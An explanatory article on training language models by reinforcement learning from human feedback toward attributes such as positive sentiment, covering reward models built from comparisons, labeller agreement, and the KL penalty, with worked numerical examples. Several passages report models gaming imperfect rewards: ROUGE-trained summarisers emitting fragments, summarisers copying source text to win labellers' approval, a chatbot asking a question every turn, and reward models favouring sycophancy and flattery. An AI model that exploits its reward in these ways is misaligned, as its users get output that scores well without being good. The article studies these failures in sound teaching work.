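# Training language models on human preferences for text attributes such as positive sentiment, and the role of the KL penalty

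## What does it mean to train a language model towards an attribute such as positive sentiment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, a program that continues text, towards what people prefer to read. The preference can be broad, such as helpfulness, or narrow, such as mood. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a model from the AI company OpenAI, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way and, separately, in "vividly descriptive" prose. One test passage ends with three people walking up to a police station counter. The original model continued with lines such as "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" The model trained for happiness had the constable look up: "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling".

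Many of the field's standard terms go back to that paper, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method later became well known through ChatGPT. During training, the model is scored on the attribute and penalized for drifting away from the model it started as. This drift is usually measured with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

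Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation y after a prompt x is therefore a product:

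π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model predicts one token at a time, and these predictions together define a probability for every possible continuation of a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. In RLHF, the prompt is the situation, the continuation is the action, and the language model being trained is the policy, written π. The reference model, written π_ref, is a frozen copy of the same model from before reinforcement learning began.

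Pretraining, the first stage of training, raises the probability that the model assigns to a large body of existing text, whatever its mood. If half the training passages that resemble a prompt turn gloomy, roughly half the model's continuations will too. Adding "please continue happily" to the prompt doesn't reliably change this, because a model fresh from pretraining continues a request as it would any other text. Lambert gives an example with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with no further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with text about governors, senators, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Present-day chatbots do respond to requests about tone, but much of that ability comes from later training, including RLHF.

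An alternative is to continue ordinary training on cheerful passages alone. This requires a suitable collection and keeps the weaknesses of imitation, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) described for summaries. Training to maximize likelihood penalizes an invented fact and an unusual synonym as the same kind of error. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every human example, including the poor ones. And a model trained only to continue human text must continue its own text when in use, so small mistakes can accumulate.

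### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples of the right answer, as long as there is a way to score the model's attempts. The model produces a complete continuation, some procedure assigns it a single number called the reward, r(x, y), and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-reward continuations more likely. The goal is a high average reward over the model's own continuations.

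The basic calculation is short. Let J be the average reward. Its gradient, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters so as to raise J fastest, is

∇J = E[ r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E stands for an average over continuations drawn from π. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the continuation y more probable. So the algorithm draws a continuation, takes a step that makes it more probable, and scales the step by the reward. In practice it first subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of recent attempts, so that continuations better than the baseline gain probability and worse ones lose it. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used a neat form of this. For each news article their system produced one summary by random sampling and another by taking the likeliest word at every step. If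 the random summary scored higher, training made it more probable; if it scored lower, less.

The model receives a score only once the text is complete. When a continuation of 24 tokens scores well because of the one word "twinkling", this simple update also raises the probability of the other 23. The method needs many samples partly because it takes many to distinguish the words that affect the score from those that happened to be nearby. Ziegler and colleagues used two million continuations in each run.

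Reinforcement learning works the same way whether the reward comes from a formula, a program or a person. A formula would require by far the fewest resources.

### Why a formula for happiness is hard to write

Positive sentiment cannot be measured just by counting cheerful words. A count would give full marks to "happy happy happy", and perhaps to "she was not happy, and no longer expected to be", but it would miss a joyful scene that uses no words from the list. People do not have an exact definition either. When the researchers on the 2019 project compared their own choices of the best continuation out of four, for sentiment and for one of their summarisation tasks, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. This suggests that they shared only a loose notion of "positive and happy".

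Before 2019, researchers who trained text generators by reinforcement learning often rewarded them for word overlap with a reference text. In summarisation the standard measure is ROUGE, which counts how many words and short word sequences from a human-written summary appear in the machine's version. When Paulus and colleagues trained a model on ROUGE, its score for single-word overlap was 41.16, compared with 38.30 for ordinary training, but human ratings of readability, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One of its summaries scored 50.00, while the ordinary model's summary of the same article scored 41.58, even though the higher-scoring summary ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Such fragments can score well because they contain the right words and ROUGE does not measure grammar.

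When the same researchers combined the ROUGE reward with the ordinary next-word objective, readability rose to 7.04 and the overlap score, at 39.87, stayed above that of ordinary training. This early result suggests that a reward for one property of a text needs to be combined with something that protects the text's other qualities. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) describes the same decay in summaries from models trained on ROUGE, which start reasonably but quickly become meaningless.

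ROUGE ranks summarisation systems fairly reliably when averaged over many documents. Part of the trouble is that reinforcement learning requires judging which of several summaries of one document is better, and ROUGE does this poorly. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The correlations for single summaries were around 0.3, and more than half of the summaries that the metrics rated as good were not good by the human ratings. The problem does not shrink as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from ordinary supervised models, but on about 50% of pairs from models trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance.

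More recently, *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, as the reward. This was surprisingly effective for training models to follow general instructions, although BLEU tracked quality poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Overlap can therefore work when each prompt comes with a good answer to compare against. It helps little with sentiment, because a passage from a novel has thousands of happy continuations that share few words, and no single one of them is the reference.

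A trained classifier is a better candidate for the reward than a word count. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive from negative Amazon product reviews, then used its confidence that a text was positive as the reward for story continuations. Human judges preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases. A likely reason is that positive sentiment in a product review differs from positive sentiment in a story, though the experiment does not rule out other causes. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a plain-language account of the project, cites the harm done by hand-programmed rewards as a reason to learn the reward from people.

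### Measuring how far the model has moved

Any reward, learned or programmed, covers only part of what makes a text good, so it matters how far training has carried the model from its starting point. The KL divergence puts a number on this. Take a text that the trained model produces, compute the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the trained model than under the reference model, and average over the trained model's texts:

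KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models assign identical probabilities.

Suppose the prompt is "She opened the letter and", and only two tokens can follow, "smiled" and "sighed". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training for happiness, the policy gives "smiled" a probability of 0.8 and "sighed" 0.2.

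| Token | π | π_ref | ln(π / π_ref) | π × ln(π / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiled | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.376 |
| sighed | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| **Sum** | | | | **0.193** |

The divergence is about 0.19 nats. A single text can have a negative log-ratio, as "sighed" does here, but the average cannot fall below zero.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence of whole continuations is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each token. Twenty-four choices like the one above would add up to about 4.6 nats, so small shifts at each token can produce a large divergence over a long text.

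The order of the two models matters. KL(π_ref, π) averages over the reference model's texts instead, and in the example it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), about 0.22 nats. The difference is small here, but it can be much larger. Suppose the trained model never produces "sighed". KL(π, π_ref) is then ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because the one text the trained model still produces is twice as likely as under the reference model. KL(π_ref, π) is infinite, because the trained model gives zero probability to a text that the reference model produces half the time.

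KL(π, π_ref) is usually called the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref, π) the forward KL. RLHF normally penalises the reverse KL. As Lambert explains, this penalty is large when the trained model puts much probability on text to which the reference model gave very low probability. The penalty is comparatively small when the trained model stops writing things that the reference model often wrote.

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a reverse KL of 10 nats over 24 tokens when training for happy continuations, and 6 nats for descriptive ones. The 10-nat target is about 0.42 nats per token, which in the example of the letter corresponds to shifting an even choice to roughly 92 to 8 at every token. Over the whole continuation, the average log-ratio is 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a typical text from the trained model is about 22,000 times likelier under that model than under the original, though individual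 texts vary widely around that figure. Keeping only one in 22,000 of the original model's continuations and sampling from those would also produce a divergence of 10 nats.

### The three steps of training

Put together, the procedure for an attribute such as happiness runs as follows.

1. **Comparisons.** The original model writes several continuations of each prompt, and people choose the one that best fits the description. In the 2019 experiments they chose one of four, and about 5,000 such choices were enough for each style.
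2. **Reward model.** A second network, usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, learns to give the chosen continuations higher scores than the rejected ones. It can then score any new text without a person present.
3. **Penalised fine-tuning.** The policy writes new continuations, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well. From each score the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty with a weight β, which sets how much reward one nat of drift costs.

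## How do human comparisons become a score for positive text?

The first two of these steps, collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model, were adapted for language from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the game score or any other programmed reward. A person watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and either picked the better one, marked a tie or answered "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average. A network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

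Using a network trained on human comparisons to score behavior saves human time. Reinforcement learning on such tasks needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and people judged less than 1% of it. With 700 comparisons, the programs nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, for which the researchers collected 5,500 comparisons. Some runs matched or beat training on the real score, but in Qbert the program never learned to pass the first level. The method also worked for backflips, which nobody had a formula to score. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do them with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

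To turn choices into numbers, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each clip has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing clip A over clip B depends on the gap between the scores:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

If two texts have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random.

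### Choosing the happiest of four continuations

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text. A labeller, working through the data company Scale AI, read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and picked one of four possible continuations, each cut off at a full stop. Offering four continuations lets the labeller compare more options for each excerpt they read, and a single choice shows that one continuation was preferred to the other three.

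For sentiment, labellers received short instructions to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, based on how the characters and narrator felt and how cheerful the events were. They had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. When a bug later reversed the sign of the reward, this rule determined what the model wrote. For descriptiveness, labellers judged how many physical details a continuation contained and how vivid they were, ignoring details about abstract facts. Labellers also studied about 50 examples that the researchers had labelled, so the written rules did not completely define the task.

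In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated text from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but the researchers found it hard to judge how well a labeller was doing. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so one person's 6 might be another's 8. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by giving those scores. Labellers also changed their standards during training as the model's text changed.

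Christiano and colleagues had also found that people could give consistent comparisons of video clips much more easily than consistent scores. In their robotics tasks, comparisons worked better than exact scores supplied by a computer, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made them hard for a network to predict.

### From a choice to a training loss

The reward model processes the excerpt and one continuation as a single text and outputs a number. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the 2019 style experiments, the network computes a number after every token, and the code keeps only the last one, which is based on the whole text.

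With four continuations y₁ to y₄ of the same excerpt x, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ))

If the labeller chose continuation b, the loss is

loss = −log P(b)

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss. The formula in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign, so minimising it would push the score of the chosen continuation below those of the others.

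Suppose the reward model gives four continuations the scores 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.6, and the labeller picks B.

| Continuation | r | exp(r) | P | Push on the score when the labeller picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.522 | −0.522 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.492 | 0.235 | +0.765 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.157 | −0.157 |
| D | −0.6 | 0.549 | 0.086 | −0.086 |

The loss is −ln 0.235, or about 1.45. If the labeller had picked A, the loss would have been 0.65. A reward model that gave all four the same score would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, whatever the labeller chose, so this model did slightly worse than one with equal scores. The last column is the negative gradient of the loss, so training raises the score of B and lowers the other three. It lowers A the most because the model had given A the highest probability.

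Labellers disagree, so the reward model cannot predict every choice. Its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often labellers choose each option. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably labellers pick one text over the other. The gap can be large when one continuation is only slightly happier than the other, but obviously so, and there may be no gap when one is ecstatic but half the labellers find it silly.

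Adding 5 to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine where zero lies. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalisation. As Hugging Face describes, the code draws continuations from the original model, measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores, and replaces each score r by (r − μ)/σ. It does this before and after training the reward model. The original model's continuations then have scores with mean 0 and variance 1, and a continuation that scores 1 is one standard deviation more positive than that model's average. The scale stays the same whenever researchers retrain the reward model, so the weight β of the KL penalty keeps a stable meaning. If all scores doubled, the same β would have half its effect.

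### Why the reward model starts as a language model

The reward model starts as a copy of the original language model, with only the new final layer set at random, because 5,000 human choices are too few to teach a network English. Training then mostly has to find which features of the text go with the labellers' choices. This may be easy for sentiment, since Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. They used each of the 5,000 labels only once, in 625 updates of eight labels each, to avoid overfitting, which means memorising particular examples at the expense of performance on new ones.

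Ziegler and colleagues tried several times, without success, to train the policy and reward model as one network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the reward. The two models start from the same weights, and sharing a network would save computation. It might also help the reward model improve along with the policy, making it harder to exploit. But they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes (a prompt with one generated continuation) for the policy, about 33 episodes per label. Keeping the shared network good at scoring required reusing the labels many times, which caused it to overfit.

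A reward model built from a language model can also inherit that model's biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two open language models, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data with identical settings. They then used the reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships. In another developer's reward models, the top answers were variations of "freedom" for those built on Llama and "love" for those built on Gemma.

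The difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, twenty times as many as the happiness task used, and even that was not enough for a third language model, Qwen. Although one-word answers are a narrow test, the result suggests that the score depends heavily on the underlying language model in cases that a small set of labels doesn't cover.

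### How noisy the labels were

To measure agreement, Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of the questions to five labellers. Two of the researchers then answered 100 of these questions. The figures below show how often two people picked the same one of four continuations, for sentiment and for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Who chose | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
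| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The margin of error is 2 percentage points for pairs of labellers and 5 for the other measured pairs. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix gives those figures for pairs of labellers.

Random mistakes partly cancel when a network learns from thousands of labels, but a habit that labellers share does not. The table offers a rough way to tell the two apart. Suppose each person finds a common best answer with probability q and otherwise picks at random from the four options. Two people with probabilities q₁ and q₂ then agree with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × q₁ × q₂. For sentiment, the agreement rates in the table give a q of about 0.42 for labellers and 0.70 for researchers, which predicts 47% agreement between the groups.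 The measured rate is close, at 44%, so the labellers seem to judge as the researchers do but with more random mistakes.

For the Reddit summaries, the same calculation predicts 52% agreement, but the measured figure is only 38%. Labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers. This suggests that the labellers shared a different idea of a good summary, though the model is too crude to prove it.

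### How many labels, and when to collect them

For style, training on more than 5,000 labels made little difference, though performance fell with fewer. In the final evaluation, three labellers judged each pair of models on 1,024 excerpts. They preferred the sentiment model trained on 5,000 labels 48% of the time and the one trained on 20,000 labels 52% of the time. For descriptiveness, the figures were 47% and 53%. The researchers did too few training runs to estimate how much results vary between runs, so such small differences mean little.

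Positive sentiment may not have been easy for the reward model to learn fully. When a sentiment classifier replaced the human labellers, a smaller version of GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. People may have been satisfied with continuations that were cheerful enough well before the learned reward matched their judgements exactly.

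Researchers can collect all the labels on the original model's text before reinforcement learning begins (offline collection), or keep labelling the policy's latest text and retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning (online collection). Offline collection is simpler, but the reward model may be unreliable on text unlike any the labellers saw. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem in the tennis-like game Pong. With offline labels, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

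Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers chose the offline and online models about equally often for sentiment (50 to 50) and descriptiveness (48 to 52). A plausible reason is that the original model already wrote some happy sentences, so the first labels covered most of the kinds of text the reward model had to score. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles.

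Online collection was hard to run. OpenAI needed each label back within about 30 minutes, and the researchers often discovered that label quality had dropped only after a training run had finished. They recommended a compromise in which people label a large batch, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, and then people label a new batch from the improved policy.

### Learning what labellers do

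In the summarisation experiments, labellers applied a different standard from the one the researchers had in mind. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each task. They told labellers to penalise statements that did not appear in the original, but did not mention copying. The trained models copied 71% of their sentences whole from the source for Reddit posts, and 98% for news articles.

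Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But they preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

Copying did help keep summaries faithful to the source. The researchers checked 30 summaries per task and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries contained only statements supported by the source, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Some copying was also selective. The news model began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative preamble. The original model also tended to skip preambles, so this does not show that the reward model recognised them.

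Labellers may have preferred copied sentences to invented ones because the copied ones were accurate, but that does not explain why they also preferred them to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suggests that labellers wanted to work fast, and that checking whether a summary copied the source was a quick way to decide. The reward model had no access to the researchers' intentions, so if labellers used this shortcut, it had to reward copying to predict their choices well.

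The same problem affects evaluation. If the people who supplied the training labels also judge the final model, a high preference rate shows that the model learned to match their choices, but not that those choices were good. Ziegler and colleagues made this point and published samples so readers could judge for themselves. The same limit applies to the 88% preference for the trained sentiment model over the original, though the labellers' choices on sentiment were closer to the researchers' own.

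### How well newer reward models judge style

More recent reward models respond to sentiment in context. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a question. Positive words scored higher when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and negative words scored higher when it asked for the worst. A simple list of happy words could not make that distinction. Most of the models also gave higher scores to common words, partly because positive words are more common in English. The effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question, when sentiment was controlled for.

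Judging the quality of creative writing is harder. *WritingPreferenceBench*, the test set in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), contains 1,800 pairs of texts that differ in creativity, style and emotional resonance, screened to remove errors and large differences in length. Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the text that people preferred only 52.7% of the time on average, close to chance. That average is uncertain because two of the models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a mistake in the table. Three models that write out their reasoning first did better overall. The best reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50% and 63%.

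Training on labels for the specific task seems to help. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 human comparisons of stories from Reddit. These models agreed with people on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge. The 78% and the 52.7% are not directly comparable because the test sets differ. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. But the *LitBench* result supports the 2019 approach of having people label the exact attribute the researchers wanted.

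General-purpose reward models can also exaggerate patterns in their training labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than 50% of cases for jargon and for vagueness.

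The training data partly explained this. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward model could still learn. The researchers then added examples in which the exaggerated answer lost. This reduced the conflict with human judgement to 32.5%, so most of the problem remained.

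Some of these habits concern the source of the text more than its content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. On average, the effect explained about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers, but it explained 4% to 16% for individual models. *SteerRM* (2026) points to a more serious weakness in many reward models. In the hard setting of the RM-Bench test, which controls for style, they do little better than chance at finding the better answer.

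Clear instructions do not always prevent such habits, even when a language model does the labelling. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma supplied preferences under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A reward model fitted to those preferences still rewarded sycophancy. This was visible because the reward was a weighted sum of named criteria, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. The researchers propose fixing the sign of each weight in advance, so that the labels affect only its size and a penalty cannot become a reward.

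## How is the model trained on that score, and where does the KL penalty enter?

A reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of any text that scores well, including text that scores well by mistake. The KL penalty limits this effect. The idea predates RLHF. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In this branch of control theory, called KL control, an agent collects reward but is penalized for departing from a given policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences, starting with melodies.

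### Tuning a melody generator

The researchers first trained a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. In validation, it predicted 92% of notes correctly, but the melodies it generated wandered, and 63.3% of their notes were in excessive repetitions of a single note.

They then wrote a reward based on rules from a textbook on composition. A melody earned points for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs, and lost points for repeating one note too often. The researchers considered these rules an incomplete measure of good music. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and trained another copy to maximise

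E[r] / c − KL(π, π_ref)

Multiplying the expression by c gives E[r] − c × KL(π, π_ref), so c, which is set to 0.5, has the same role as β.

Jaques and colleagues compared three training algorithms. Two of them, Ψ-learning and G-learning, came from this objective. The third was a form of Q-learning that added log π_ref to the reward. This encourages likely notes but leaves out the part of the KL divergence that encourages variety. The table gives results for 100,000 melodies from each network.

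| Measure | Original | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The size of each reward mattered. The model lost 100 points each time it repeated itself excessively, and such repetition almost disappeared. It earned only 3 points, at the end of the melody, for a unique highest or lowest note, and unique highest notes became rarer.

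The researchers also trained a network on the rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network. That is a probability of 0.026, the same as for a random choice among the 38 possible actions, so this network had kept almost nothing of what the original had learned from songs. The other three stayed closer to the original, even after three million training steps.

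In a listening test with 192 ratings, people heard pairs of melodies and chose the one they preferred. They rated melodies from all three tuned networks significantly higher than those from the original. The test did not include the network trained on the rules alone, so its results cannot show how much the penalty contributed. Listeners liked the Q-learning and Ψ-learning melodies about equally, so there is no sign that the variety term mattered to them.

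A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, had more mixed results. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The tuned network tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms, partly because the original network already gave carbon a high probability. A KL penalty does little to prevent poor outputs that were already likely under the original network.

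### Chatbots that learned to be cheerful

Two years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used KL control to train chatbots on people's reactions. They put online more than 40 chatbots trained on film dialogue or Reddit conversations, and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They then trained new chatbots on this fixed set of conversations. Networks trained this way are prone to overestimating the value of unusual replies, because they can't try those replies and correct their estimates.

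The reward depended mostly on how users responded, including the length of the conversation, the number of words they typed, how often they laughed (measured by counting "ha"), and the sentiment of their messages, as judged by a network trained to predict emojis. Chatbots also earned points for staying close to the meaning of the user's message and for asking questions. A question word and a question mark were enough to earn the points for questions, regardless of how the user responded.

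Ninety crowd workers chatted with the resulting bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The table shows three of these and the total for all five, out of 35.

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.58 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning with KL control | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.56 | 13.98 |
| Ψ-learning with KL control | 2.33 | 3.73 | 3.47 | 14.67 |

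Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The chatbots trained with the KL penalty wrote more plausible English and became polite, supportive and cheerful. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was "so happy that you're not alone". The researchers had not rewarded cheerful wording directly. They noticed the change after training and measured it by counting phrases such as "thanks", "you're not alone" and "nice to hear".

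The KL-controlled models scored significantly higher overall than the models without it, though even the best fluency rating was below the middle of the scale. Jaques and colleagues also compared the trained models with the chatbot before reinforcement learning, and found that they drew more positive reactions from users but did not get higher quality ratings. The penalty prevented most of the damage from training on a crude reward, but the reward was still not a good measure of conversation.

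The researchers trained a separate chatbot on each reward, all with KL control. The one trained on users' sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.40. The one trained on explicit upvotes and downvotes scored lower, at 13.00, probably because users rarely voted. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so this ranking is only suggestive.

### The penalised reward for language models

Ziegler and colleagues followed both of these papers when they added a KL penalty to the training of GPT-2. Instead of using the reward model's score r directly, they gave each continuation the reward

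R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The average log-ratio over the policy's own continuations is KL(π, π_ref), so maximising the average of R is the same as maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence. The algorithm can estimate this objective from a sample of continuations instead of summing over all of the more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens.

The weight β converts nats into units of reward. Hugging Face gives a starting β of 0.15 for the style tasks. A continuation that is 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model has a log-ratio of 10, so it loses 1.5 points at that weight. Because the scores are normalised, it would have to score 1.5 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty.

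The reward model gives one score to the whole text, but the log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The training code therefore applies the penalty at each token and adds r at the last token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement.

Hugging Face illustrates this with the prompt "usually" and the continuation ", he would". The table uses the log-probabilities and the score of 0.4 from that example, with β set to 0.15. The last column adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the text.

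| Token | log π | log π_ref | Log-ratio | Reward | Reward from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.6528 | −3.3213 | −0.3315 | 0.050 | 0.361 |
| he | −5.0406 | −4.9980 | −0.0426 | 0.006 | 0.311 |
| would | −3.2339 | −3.8690 | 0.6351 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 | 0.305 |

The total, 0.361, is the score of 0.4 minus 0.15 times the summed log-ratio of 0.261. The KL term lowers the total for "would", which the policy has made more likely, and raises it slightly for the comma, which the policy has made less likely. The explanation accompanying the original example mistakenly adds the penalty, which the formula subtracts.

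Splitting the penalty across tokens makes it easier to assign credit. A token can affect what comes after it but not what came before, so the algorithm evaluates each token by the rewards from that point on. In the example, the comma's log-ratio does not count toward "would". The score r is not split, so it counts toward every token.

### The training loop

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so the reference model already produced book-like prose. They also built a sampling temperature of 0.7 into the model, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from this adjusted model rather than from GPT-2 as released. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that leaving out the temperature adjustment made the KL divergence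 rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate.

The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy network outputs next-token probabilities and a value, which estimates the reward still to come. Each token's advantage is based on the difference between the reward that follows it and the estimated value, and measures whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. The estimated value serves as a more precise version of the baseline that simpler algorithms subtract from the reward.

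One round of training on the style tasks went as follows.

1. The policy read 1,024 excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more tokens for each.
2. The code cut each continuation at the first full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and the reward model scored the result. A continuation with no full stop in that range got a fixed score of −1, one standard deviation below the original model's average.
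3. The reference model computed the probability of every token that the policy had written, which gave the log-ratios and the penalty.
4. PPO calculated the advantages and went through the batch four times, making tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Training used two million continuations, or about 1,950 rounds. When the researchers collected labels offline, the reward model and the reference model stayed fixed throughout.

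PPO limits how far the policy can profitably move in each round. Let q be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the continuation was written, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( q × A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where clip replaces values below 0.8 or above 1.2 with those limits. Suppose the policy gave "twinkling" a probability of 1% and the word turned out well. Raising it to 1.2% improves the objective, but raising it further in the same round brings no more benefit.

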